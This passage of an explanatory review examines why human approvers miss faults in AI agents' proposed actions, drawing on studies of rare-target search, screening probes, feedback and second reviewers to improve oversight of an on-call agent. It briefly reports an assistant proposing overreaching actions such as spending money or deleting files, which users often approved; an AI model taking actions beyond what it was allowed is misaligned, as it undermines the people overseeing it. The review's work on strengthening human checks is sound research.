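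Yan's second group provides a rough test of the effect of prevalence. An AI model screened the actions first, let eight necessary ones through, and sent the other ten to the user, so overreaching actions made up seven of the user's ten decisions (70%). This group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, which was no lower than the first group's rate. The rate should have been lower if people catch more faults when faults are more common.

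The increase from 40% to 46% could easily be chance. The groups also differed in more than prevalence, since the second made fewer decisions and knew that a model had already handled some. Both prevalences were also well above the range where the low-prevalence effect is usually strong. Still, the result provides no evidence that making faults more common is enough to make people catch them.

A third group wrote rules in advance for whether the assistant could always, sometimes or never do things such as spend money or delete files. People could pick "ask" to postpone the decision, and they did so for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because each person's rules determined which actions they were asked about, but it suggests that requiring approval offers little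 protection if the person usually approves.

### Do professionals defer to AI?

Professionals also miss AI mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers are better at correcting a wrong score when they're told it came from a colleague rather than an AI. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student's exercise, already scored 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, each marked right or wrong. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers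 told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own scores.

When the original score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair score, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance from the fair score by 22%. When the original score was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference.

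The AI label made teachers correct one kind of error less, but it accounted for only a small part of the error that remained. Teachers also left scores from colleagues well short of fair, even though every answer was marked for them. Goulas et al. suggest that teachers took a harsh score as a sign that the AI was competent. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers asked about the AI's competence only after teachers had chosen a grade.

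This experiment doesn't test the effect of rare errors, because every AI score was wrong. Each teacher also saw only one score, so none could learn how often the AI erred. An approver who has watched an agent handle 50 incidents correctly has a much better reason to trust it than these teachers had.

Professionals can also trust an AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's opinion and their own information as independent evidence.

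An approver could easily make that second mistake. Suppose the agent blames a log message for an outage, and the engineer opens the log, finds the message and feels reassured. The engineer has confirmed that the message exists but has learned little about whether it caused the outage. Looking at a graph the agent never used would be a better check.

### An experiment in which rare cases were easier

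*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to applying the low-prevalence effect here. It covers systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. The cases passed on can be very unbalanced. In one test, removing more and more galaxies of one type from the AI's training data raised that type's share of the cases passed on from 51% to 90%.

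To see how the mix of galaxies affects people's judgments, researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the 226 who had stayed on the task. Each person looked at 150 images that an AI had passed on and decided whether the galaxy in each was smooth. Half the galaxies were smooth in one group, 90% in another and 10% in the third. Participants saw six examples of each type beforehand but never found out whether their answers were right. The best performers could win a bonus.

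Here is how often people classified each type correctly:

| Share of the images that were of this type | Smooth galaxies | Non-smooth galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 86% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% |
| 90% | 62% | about 65% |

(The two approximate figures follow from each group's overall accuracy.)

People did worst on whichever type of galaxy was common, which is the opposite of what the low-prevalence effect predicts. With smooth galaxies as the targets, they missed 38% at 90% prevalence, 28% at 50% and 21% at 10%.

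The criterion was mainly what changed, as in most picture searches, but it moved in the opposite direction. By the formulas given earlier, the criterion for calling a galaxy smooth was about 0.4 when smooth galaxies were common, 0.1 when they made up half the images, and −0.2 when they were rare. Sensitivity stayed between about 1.2 and 1.4.

#### Why did it go the other way?

Pesenti and colleagues think that the unbalanced mixture violated people's expectations. They compare it to a multiple-choice exam in which the answer has been C five times in a row. A student may start to doubt the sixth C, however good the reasons for it, because exams don't usually have the same answer so many times in a row.

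Participants' answers are consistent with this. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, participants called only about 57% smooth. If they had judged each image as the balanced group did, they would have called about 67% smooth. They seem to have shifted their answers towards an even split.

Pesenti and colleagues also found that, in the unbalanced groups, a change from one answer to the other was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. They take this as a sign that the runs made people uneasy. But the pattern would appear even if people judged every image without thinking about the ones before. If most galaxies are smooth, for example, long runs will usually be runs of "smooth", so the change that ends one will usually be to "non-smooth", and that answer was right only about one time in five. Pesenti and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and don't consider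 it conclusive.

Another possible explanation is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people without feedback widen a category as its members become rarer. Lyu and colleagues think that concept change also comes from people noticing how often they give the same answer, which would make the two explanations similar.

#### What this means for approvals

The experiment is good evidence that rarity alone doesn't always make people miss more. The rare type made up 10% of the images, a level at which many search experiments find the low-prevalence effect. People also judged one case at a time, as they would in an approval queue, instead of searching a crowded picture as in those experiments. So we can't apply miss rates from visual search directly to approvers.

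But this result doesn't show that approvers would get better at catching faults as faults became rarer. The participants got no feedback, while approvers usually see the service recover after they click Approve. The participants also didn't see an answer from the AI, so they had no recommendation to rely on. If violated expectations caused the result, it also depends on what people expected. Someone who has just seen six examples of each type of galaxy might reasonably expect an even mixture, but approvers wouldn't expect half of a good agent's proposals to be faulty, so a long run of sound ones wouldn't surprise them.

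The result may be more relevant to queues where faults are common. Many teams would like an agent to handle routine repairs alone and pass on only the doubtful ones, which makes faults a larger share of what the approver sees. Pesenti and colleagues found something similar with chest X-rays, where the rarer of two diagnoses made up 3.2% of the training images. When the AI passed on a tenth of new cases, these included 38% to 48% of the cases with the rarer diagnosis. If that diagnosis was equally rare among the new cases, it would have made up 12% to 16% of the cases passed on, compared with about 3% of all new cases.

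In visual search, such a rise in prevalence would probably reduce misses. But the people judging galaxies missed more of a type when it was more common, and Yan's participants approved no fewer overreaching actions when an AI had screened out many of the harmless ones. Neither experiment gave people feedback after each decision, so approvers who learn which proposals were faulty might respond differently.

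## Do reviewers miss fewer faults when they are shown more of them?

In the simulated video surveillance mentioned earlier, people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours. When there were 25, they missed about 25%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013).

Making real threats more common is no remedy, because missing 25% of 25 threats means missing about six, compared with about one when reviewers miss 45% of two. A team could instead add harmless faulty proposals to the approval queue as probe trials, so that engineers see faults more often without the agent making more mistakes.

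### Common targets and short bursts

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more of the rare targets.

One method that failed was having people look for a common target and a rare one at the same time. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a version in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of the pictures and a gun in 1%. Finding the bottles didn't help people find the guns. They add that when people were looking for tools in general, a common tool did help them find a rare one, so a common target may help if it is the same kind of object.

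The successful method was to insert short bursts of trials in which targets were common. People searched X-rays of luggage for guns and knives in 1,000 trials at 2% prevalence, with no feedback. Among these, Wolfe and colleagues placed ten bursts of 40 trials at 50% prevalence and told people after each burst trial whether they had been right. The miss rate in the 2% trials was then no higher than in the bursts.

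The bursts had two costs. They made the job 40% longer, and they increased false alarms. Sensitivity stayed about the same.

Caruso and colleagues suggest that the bursts worked because they were the only trials with feedback, so people used them to judge how common weapons were. An approver would be harder to convince that faults are common, because ordinary approvals also bring feedback whenever a service recovers.

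Chen and Howe report that the benefit also fades over a few dozen trials. A baggage screener can get through that many bags in a few minutes, while an engineer might take weeks to see as many proposals. These experiments don't show whether the benefit fades with the number of decisions or with time.

Wolfe and other colleagues tested a burst of frequent threats on newly trained airport screeners in 2013. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they examined five sets of X-rays for guns, knives and bombs, and threats were common in the fourth set but rare in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice could explain some of this, since the fifth set came last, but the screeners had worked through three sets with rare threats before the burst.

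Here the burst improved screeners' sensitivity and made them more willing to report a threat. Chen and Howe say the same happened in a study of cytologists, and suggest that bursts improve sensitivity only in tasks where rarity had reduced it.

### Scattering probes through the work

Becker and colleagues tested whether the extra targets could be scattered among the real trials instead of shown in a burst. Scattering them would avoid long interruptions to people's real work and let an employer see when someone's performance was slipping.

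In the first of four experiments, 102 students looked for a T among shapes that resembled it. Each student did one block of 250 trials in which a T appeared 10% of the time, and another block with 50 extra trials added. For 50 of the students, the extra trials were probes scattered at random, each containing a T. For the other 52, the extra trials came in one burst halfway through, and half of them contained a T. After each extra trial, a message showed whether there had been a T, and a red circle marked where it was. The other trials had no feedback.

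Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the real trials, and neither was reliably better. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. With the extra trials, students also looked slightly longer before deciding there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

#### Probes help with what they contain

The second experiment tested whether practice with one target helps people find another. 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Each letter appeared in 10% of the 150 real trials, and Becker and colleagues varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better students became at finding a letter in the real trials. An improvement of 0.8 would usually count as large.

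| Share of probes that contained the letter | Improvement in finding it |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the probes, even though they searched for longer in this experiment too. The −0.16 could easily be chance.

This is a serious limitation for an approval queue. If all of a team's fake faults were needless restarts, its engineers might get better at spotting needless restarts but not at noticing a lagging replica.

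The third experiment was the eye-tracking study described earlier, in which probes led students to look at more of the targets without examining more shapes overall. This time, 80% of the probes contained one letter and 20% contained the other. Adding the probes reduced the share of targets missed from 32.0% to 24.4%. Students also found a target after examining about nine shapes instead of ten.

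#### Did people become better searchers or just readier to say yes?

False alarms didn't rise detectably in any of the four experiments. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that probes improved sensitivity, although they acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate it.

A small rise in false alarms would have been hard to detect. If students raised false alarms on 1% of the displays without a target, then by the formulas given earlier, a lower criterion alone could have increased the share of targets found from 68% to 75.6% while raising false alarms to only about 1.8%. The eye movements are better evidence that something besides the criterion changed, because a student who is only more willing to say "target" has no reason to look at more of the targets.

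#### Is the feedback necessary?

In the fourth experiment, 81 students did a similar task, but only some got feedback on the probes. For the others, the probes looked like any other trial. Across both groups, probes raised the share of targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%, and the improvement didn't differ reliably between the groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common.

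They still recommend feedback, partly because students who got it found 75% of targets and the others found 68%. But these averages include the block without probes, in which nobody got feedback, and the gap between the groups was not reliably smaller there. So the students who got feedback may simply have been better at the task.

The other reason for giving feedback is more convincing. Without feedback, people miss about 30% of the probes, and a missed probe can't make targets seem more common. An approval queue would need feedback anyway, because an engineer who approves a fake repair has to be told that nothing has been repaired.

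Becker and colleagues used one probe for every three to five real trials. At that rate, a queue of 1,000 real proposals, only 20 of them faulty, would need 200 to 333 fake ones. Their experiments don't show whether fewer probes would help.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports already use a version of this method. A threat image projection system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message, either that the threat they reported was fictional or that they missed one. Many countries require these systems. Under European Union rules, screeners who find too few of the fictional threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

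There is some evidence that showing screeners fictional threats helps them find real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may also have better equipment or training, so the comparison doesn't show that the fictional threats caused the difference. Becker and colleagues note that performance data from the system are classified, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how well it works.

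The share of fictional threats that screeners find is easier to study. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners found 88% at one European airport and between about 80% and 90% in earlier studies. Screeners might not find 88% of real weapons, because a smuggler chooses where to hide a weapon, while the system may put a fictional one somewhere obvious.

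Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at the airport to rate 600 of these images, and the screeners rated 34% as flawed or unrealistic. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem was much more common when the system added the weapon to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

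Screeners shown unrealistic images could learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon. Engineers could likewise learn to catch all the fake proposals without checking any replicas, if the fakes always arrived when no alert was active or lacked the usual link to the logs. The team's records would then show an excellent detection rate, but real faults would still get through.

#### Scoring individual engineers

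Airports also use fictional threats to assess individual screeners. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining a lot of data before judging anyone and using a large collection of images that represents the threats screeners are meant to find.

On-call teams would struggle to collect enough data to measure each engineer's miss rate. If an engineer missed 4 of 20 fake faults, the measured miss rate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 44%. It would make more sense to combine the results for the whole team and use them to find out which kinds of fault people miss.

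### When more targets bring more false alarms

Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, has two radiologists read each mammogram and calls in a third if they disagree. Chen and Howe asked whether the time for the second reading would be better spent looking at fake cancers. In their alternative, one person read each real image and also read many catch trials, which are images with a planted target. This kept the workload about the same.

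Chen and Howe tested whether people miss fewer targets when they are shown more of them. Their volunteers, mostly students, searched artificial images. Targets appeared in 4% of the regular images, and harmless lookalikes appeared in another 4%. Chen and Howe then added about seven catch trials, each containing a target, for every ten regular images, which raised overall prevalence to 44%. They told the volunteers about the catch trials and their purpose, since a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

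In the first experiment, the target was a faint letter T on a noisy background. In the second, it was a disc with a fuzzy edge, representing a malignant tumour, among sharp-edged discs representing benign ones. Volunteers in both experiments probably found more targets with catch trials than with double reading (odds of about nine to one). But in the second experiment, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell targets from non-targets, was about the same under both methods, so Chen and Howe advised against trying catch trials in a clinic.

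The study was small, with seven pairs of readers in each experiment. It compared catch trials with a second reader, which is a demanding standard. It didn't test whether a single reader does better with catch trials than without them, which is what a team with one engineer on call would want to know.

The volunteers became more willing to report a target even though they knew that many of the targets were planted. A team could therefore probably tell its engineers about fake faults and still keep some of the effect.

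#### Clear faults and doubtful ones

Task difficulty may explain why false alarms rose so much with the fuzzy discs and hardly at all in the experiments by Becker and colleagues. A T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks straight at it, so a person who is more willing to report a T will still rarely report an L by mistake. A fuzzy disc is easy to confuse with the background, so anyone who becomes more willing to report discs will also report more patches of noise.

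A proposal to fail over to a replica could be easy or hard to judge. If the replica is 90 seconds behind, anyone who sees the number will recognize the danger, so probes with fake faults might help mainly by getting engineers to look. A lag of five seconds is harder to judge, and an engineer who has just seen several fake faults might reject a failover that should have gone ahead.

If probes cut the miss rate in the queue of 1,000 proposals from 40% to 30% but raised false alarms from 1% to 3%, the approver would catch two more faults and block about 20 more sound repairs. This would be worthwhile only if approving a faulty proposal did at least ten times as much harm as blocking a sound one, before counting the time spent on the probes. A faulty repair that lost customer orders might do that much harm, but one that only caused a needless restart almost certainly wouldn't.

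### Changing which cases come with feedback

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) kept the real cases the same and changed only the cases that people got feedback on. They ran the experiment on DiagnosUs, a website where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Companies use labels like these to train AI models.

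The 290 participants looked at images of white blood cells and decided which were blasts, the cancerous type. Two-thirds of the images were real work, with no feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, which participants saw after responding. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images for some participants and 50% for others. Some participants answered yes or no, and others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

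When half the feedback images showed blasts, participants missed fewer of the blasts in the real work. They also raised more false alarms, so the two error rates became much closer. This happened with both kinds of answer.

Counting the real work and the feedback images together, blasts rose only from 20% to 30% of what people saw. But people learned the right answer only on the feedback images, where blasts were much more common. As in the burst experiments, this probably made blasts seem more common than they were in the real work.

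#### Combining several people's answers

Epping and colleagues also tested whether they could reduce misses after people had answered. They combined the answers of nine people for each image, and counted the image as a blast if the average was above 50%. These are the miss rates for participants whose feedback images were 20% blasts:

| Kind of answer | One person | Nine people combined |
|---|---|---|
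| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probability | 35–40% | Well below 28% |
| Probability, recalibrated for each person | 58% | About 55% |
| Probability, recalibrated for each person and again for the group | Not applicable | 9% |

Asking for probabilities didn't make individuals miss fewer blasts, but it made their combined answers more useful. Suppose four people think there is an 80% chance that a cell is a blast, and five think there is a 40% chance. In a yes-or-no vote, they would decide five to four that it isn't a blast. But the average of their probabilities is about 58%, so averaging would count it as one.

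Recalibration adjusts people's probabilities so that they match how often blasts actually occur. If someone says "30%" about a set of images and 60% of them turn out to be blasts, the adjustment raises that person's 30% towards 60%. Epping and colleagues used this formula, in which p is the original probability and f is the adjusted one:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α × ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

They chose α and β by comparing people's answers on the feedback images with the truth. If both were 2.5, an invented value, a probability of 36% would become 74%, and 10% would become 5%.

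Adjusting each person's answers separately made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues think each person had seen too few feedback images for a stable correction. But even a perfect correction could increase misses. When only 20% of cells are blasts, a doubtful cell is probably not a blast, so an accurate estimate of its chance of being one will usually be below 50%. Counting every cell below 50% as harmless means missing many of the doubtful blasts.

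The second adjustment, to the group's average, fixed a different problem. If nine people each think a cell is somewhat suspicious, their agreement is stronger evidence than any one opinion, but averaging their answers doesn't account for this. Roughly 75% of images with an average between about 29% and 43% were blasts. The adjustment moved many of these above 50%, and misses fell to 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%.

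This is the largest improvement in the experiment, but an on-call team could rarely use it because it needs nine opinions on every proposal and a large set of cases with known answers. Asking a single approver for a probability would be more practical. The team could then ask for more checks whenever the approver put the chance of a fault above, say, 10%, rather than only when a fault seemed more likely than not.

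Adding more people doesn't always help. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students missed 51% of blasts when only 10% of cells were blasts. Taking a majority vote among seven students raised the miss rate further. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about a blast, the majority is even more likely to be wrong.

The misses also affected AI models that Epping and colleagues trained on the labels. A model trained on the yes-or-no answers in the table missed 24% of blasts. A team that uses past approvals to improve its agent could have a similar problem, because every faulty repair an approver missed would go into the data as an example of a good one.

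### Telling people that they missed something

False feedback can also make targets seem more common. In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012) told people in one group that they had missed a target 20% of the time when they had correctly said there was none. This group then found more of the real targets, but also raised more false alarms.

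Schwark and colleagues reasoned that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. This policy is sensible at 50% prevalence, but it leads to a high miss rate when targets are rare, because there are few targets to miss and many chances to raise a false alarm. If 2% of proposals are faulty, an approver with a d′ of 2 who balances the two errors will make about 12 of each per 1,000 proposals, and so miss about 60% of the 20 faults.

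False reports of misses upset this balance. If the approver believed there had been about 190 more misses (about 20% of the sound proposals approved), 12 false alarms would seem far too few. The approver would start rejecting more proposals to bring the numbers of misses and false alarms closer together.

Caruso and colleagues describe a later experiment with mammograms in which exaggerated reports of misses reversed the low-prevalence effect, making people too ready to report cancer.

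False feedback would be hard to justify in an approval queue. An engineer who was told that a sound failover had lost customer orders might spend the night trying to recover them, or undo a repair that was working. The engineer would also learn to distrust evidence that had correctly shown the replica was up to date. Once the team discovered the deception, they would have good reason to doubt every later report of a mistake. Probes can make faults seem more common without causing these problems, because each probe really is faulty and the engineer gets true feedback on whether they caught it.

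### What a fake fault would need

Fake faults have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. Becker and colleagues found no benefit for a target that never appeared in the probes. A study of simulated baggage screening, reported by the University of Illinois, found that practice at finding some knives transferred poorly to knives of other sizes. In the AutoCAMS experiments, students who had learned in training that the aid could miss a fault were no better at noticing a wrong diagnosis.

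The faults in a burst don't have to match the real ones exactly. Wolfe's bursts worked even though their guns and knives were different from those in the real trials. A team could therefore start with faulty proposals from its own past incidents and vary the details. It would need several kinds of fault, such as failovers to lagging replicas, restarts that hide a memory leak and commands aimed at the wrong service. It would also need to keep adding new ones, because a better agent will make different mistakes.

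This would leave engineers unprepared for mistakes the agent has never made before. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set of probes might help people find any member of a broad category, such as weapons, but nobody has shown that it does.

Making a fake proposal realistic is harder than adding a gun to an X-ray, because the evidence of the fault is outside the proposal. If a fake proposal asks to promote a lagging replica, an approver who checks the monitoring page will see the replica's true lag, which may be close to zero. If it is, the approver would reasonably approve the proposal and then be told this was a mistake. Putting false numbers on the monitoring page would be dangerous, because other people may rely on it.

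A safer approach is to leave the evidence alone and change the proposal. If the payment service is running out of memory, for example, the team could submit a fake proposal to restart the checkout page instead. Everything the engineer looks up would be true and would show that the proposal is wrong. For faults that need unusual conditions, such as a lagging replica, the team could replay the records of an old incident on a separate copy of its monitoring pages. Engineers would know this was an exercise, so they might check more carefully than during a real outage.

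A fake proposal that appears during an outage takes up the engineer's time while customers are waiting. One that appears on a quiet afternoon is less disruptive, but it doesn't test whether the engineer still checks when busy, and the flight simulations suggest that people stop checking then. A team might compromise by using fake proposals only in minor incidents.

Above all, a fake repair must never run. Unlike a fictional gun in an X-ray, a fake failover could do real harm, because the system would lose orders if it carried it out. It would be safer to create fake proposals in a separate program that has no permission to change anything. Labelling them as fake in a database isn't enough, because a software error could cause the system to ignore the label. When the engineer clicks either button, the page should immediately say that the proposal was a test and nothing has changed. Otherwise,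 an engineer who clicked Approve could keep waiting for the repair.

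## Do changes to the review procedure reduce misses?

Instead of adding fake faults to the queue, a team could change how people review it, for example by adding a delay, a checklist or a second engineer. Most of these changes would be easier to introduce, but several that sound sensible have failed to reduce misses in picture-search experiments.

### Correcting the last answer

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, a key that let people reverse their previous answer cut the rise in misses at 2% prevalence from 19 percentage points to 6. It added almost no false alarms, and their rate at that prevalence stayed at 0.03%.

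Later experiments found smaller benefits. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips report in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search* that a substantial effect remained in the 2009 study by Van Wert and colleagues. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) had people look for a T among Ls and also found that corrections reduced the effect without eliminating it.

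Both sets of results can be true if the searches differed in difficulty. In a 2008 study by Anina Rich and colleagues, the correction key eliminated the effect when the search was easy, such as finding a horizontal line among vertical ones, but not when it was harder. A hammer among birds and clothes is also fairly easy to recognize. Someone who misses it may have pressed the usual key too soon and will want to take the answer back. In a harder search, people often never look at the target, or they look at it and decide it is something else, so they think they were right and have no reason to press the correction key.

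An approver can make either kind of mistake. A 30-second delay before each repair would let an engineer who noticed the replica's lag just after clicking Approve cancel the failover. The delay would not stop the failover if the engineer had already read the lag and accepted it.

The approver in the invented queue approves 978 of 1,000 proposals, so a 30-second wait on each approval would add about eight hours in total. A team could avoid most of that by delaying only repairs that are hard to reverse.

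Asking reviewers "Are you sure?" is less promising. In face-matching experiments, people missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches made up 10% of the pairs than when they made up 50%, even when they had to say how certain they were of every decision. A second look at the faces didn't remove the effect either.

### Slowing people down

People who miss rare targets tend to answer quickly. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried to slow people down by giving them "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, report that people who got the tickets took longer to answer "nothing there" but were no more accurate, and that their sensitivity and criterion didn't change.

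Peltier and Becker suggest that people made up their minds at the usual speed, stopped searching, and then waited until it was safe to answer. Fleck and Mitroff also objected that participants had a second task, because they had to keep track of their own speed while they searched, and that some may have put off starting the search.

Researchers have also tried slowing people down without relying on them to watch the clock. Rich and colleagues made people wait a minimum time before answering, but the low-prevalence effect remained, according to *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017). Kunar, Rich and Wolfe showed people half of the letters first and added the rest a second later. In one experiment the first half filled one side of the screen, and in another the two halves were mixed together. In both experiments, people missed more targets at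 2% prevalence than at 50%, and splitting the display didn't reduce their errors.

An approval page could keep the Approve button inactive for 20 seconds. These experiments suggest that many engineers would decide in the first five seconds and spend the other 15 answering messages. Longer reviews are often better, but the AutoCAMS students who caught the wrong diagnosis probably slowed down because something looked odd, and a timer can't make an approver notice that the lag is unusual.

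### Showing people what they haven't checked

People have a poor memory for where they have looked. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, describe an experiment in which people examined a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else had looked. If people can't tell which parts of a picture they have skipped, an eye tracker might help by showing them.

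Peltier and Becker tested whether marking the areas people had already looked at reduced misses when only 10% of searches contained a target. In three experiments, people looked for Waldo, a small cartoon figure hidden in a crowded scene. In the last, they looked for a T among 24 letters. For some participants, the picture started under a grey tint, which cleared from each area they looked at. For others, each area turned grey after they had looked at it and moved on. In one experiment, the computer cleared the tint area by area at a fixed pace, without an eye tracker.

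| Search and type of feedback | Miss rate, without and with feedback | False alarm rate, without and with | Seconds before a correct "absent" answer, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo, tint clears where people look | 35%, 25% | 15%, 12% | 31, 38 |
| Waldo, visited areas turn grey | 34%, 47% | 9%, 10% | 30, 19 |
| Waldo, tint clears at a fixed pace | 29%, 41% | 22%, 27% | 28, 28 |
| Letters, visited areas turn grey | 65%, 68% | 2%, 3% | 5.5, 6.4 |
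| Letters, tint clears where people look | 65%, 63% | 2%, 6% | 5.5, 6.9 |

The first version seemed to help, but the same method did not reliably change accuracy with letters. Two versions made people worse at finding Waldo. When visited areas turned grey, people went back to an area 13% of the time, compared with 30% without feedback. Each area contained many figures, so someone who looked at the wrong figure first may never have returned to find Waldo.

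Drew and Williams found similar results in six experiments with 109 people, who searched for a faint shape in outdoor scenes or artificial textures. In three, people could hold down a key to see which areas they had or hadn't looked at. In another, they couldn't avoid the feedback, and they took much longer but were no more accurate.

Only one of the six experiments showed a benefit. In that experiment, after people gave their first answer, the computer showed them the ten areas they had looked at the least and let them change their answer. Accuracy, measured as the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, rose from 66% to 79%. But the target was in one of those ten areas on only about 8% of the trials that had a target, and people didn't do better on those trials. The benefit disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with targets at 50% prevalence instead of 25%. They concluded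 that the original result was probably a false positive.

In an approval queue, the equivalent would be a page that lists which graphs and logs the engineer hasn't opened. This could work better than gaze feedback, which shows only where someone hasn't looked, because a team knows which evidence matters for each kind of repair. For example, the page could show that the engineer hasn't opened the replication lag graph.

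The engineer could still open every reading on the page without taking it in, as in the AutoCAMS experiments. If the page ticks off each graph as soon as the engineer opens it, the tick could also discourage a second look, as the grey areas seem to have done. Asking the engineer to type in the current lag might work better, but nobody appears to have tested this in an approval queue.

### Asking a different question

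In picture searches, the change that reduced the low-prevalence effect most was similarity search, in which participants pick the item that looks most like the target in every display, whether or not a target is there. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments on this method, with about 40 adults each. People given ordinary instructions showed a strong low-prevalence effect, but the researchers couldn't detect one when people used similarity search.

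There are two likely reasons this helps. People can't stop early by answering "nothing there", because they have to make a choice for every display. They also don't have to decide how much evidence is enough, because they only have to find the best candidate. But a baggage screener who points to the most gun-like object in every bag still has to decide whether it is a gun.

*Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* added that second decision. Participants clicked on the most T-like shape and then said whether it was a T. They were less likely to identify a real T as a T when Ts were rare. In another experiment, people watched road videos, clicked on the most hazardous place, and said whether a driver would need to respond to it. They found the hazards equally well at both prevalences, but were less likely to say a response was needed when hazards were rare.

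Similarity search may fix failures to find the target but leave people with a stricter criterion for reporting it. An approver could do the equivalent by naming the weakest step in the proposed fix before choosing Approve or Deny. For the failover, an engineer might write "we could lose orders if the replica is behind", which would be a good reason to check the lag.

This translation is untested. People can compare shapes at a glance, but an engineer may need to know the system well to spot the weakest step in a repair. After a few weeks, engineers might also start pasting the same sentence every time. The road experiment suggests that even engineers who named the right step could still decide that 90 seconds of lag was nothing to worry about.

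A team could take some of these final decisions away from the approver. Once an engineer has named replication lag as the weak point, a program could read the lag and block the failover if it exceeded a limit the team set in advance. That limit would stay the same however rarely a replica fell behind. The engineer would still have to make judgements that have no number to check, such as whether a restart will hide the real fault. The team could ask for the probability of a fault in these cases instead of a yes or no, though Epping and colleagues got their largest gains only by recalibrating the answers of nine people.

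### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two engineers each miss 30% of faulty proposals, and a proposal goes ahead only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, so that one engineer missing a fault doesn't make the other any more or less likely to miss it, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the faults get past both and the pair catches 91%. If they always miss the same faults, they catch only 70%, the same as one engineer alone.

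The engineers can miss the same faults even if they never speak to each other, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose there are 100 faults, and the evidence for 25 of them is on a page that neither engineer can open. Each engineer misses those 25 and a random five of the other 75, so each misses 30 in total. Of those 75, they both miss only about 0.33 faults on average. Together they miss about 25 faults and catch about 75, compared with 70 for one engineer alone.

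#### How much do misses overlap?

Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, measured this overlap by showing people each display twice, mixed in among hundreds of others. If a person misses a share m₁ of targets the first time and m₂ the second, random errors should lead them to miss m₁ × m₂ both times. If the display itself causes the errors, the share missed twice should be as large as the smaller of m₁ and m₂. The overlap is how far the actual result lies between these two predictions:

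overlap = (share missed both times − m₁m₂) / (smaller of m₁ and m₂ − m₁m₂)

When 34 people searched for a T among Ls, the overlap between each person's misses on different occasions averaged 0.20 when the T stood apart from other letters and 0.30 when it was in a crowded cluster. Most misses were therefore random, and someone who missed a T once would often find the same T on another occasion.

People are more likely to repeat a miss when targets are harder to see. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched displays that could contain two Ts. When one T was faint, people missed a T on both presentations of 17.8% of the displays, compared with 4.8% when both Ts were clear. *Errors in visual search* reports that drawing attention to easily overlooked targets reduced repeated misses somewhat. The method that worked was highlighting the position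 of every item, which also slowed people down.

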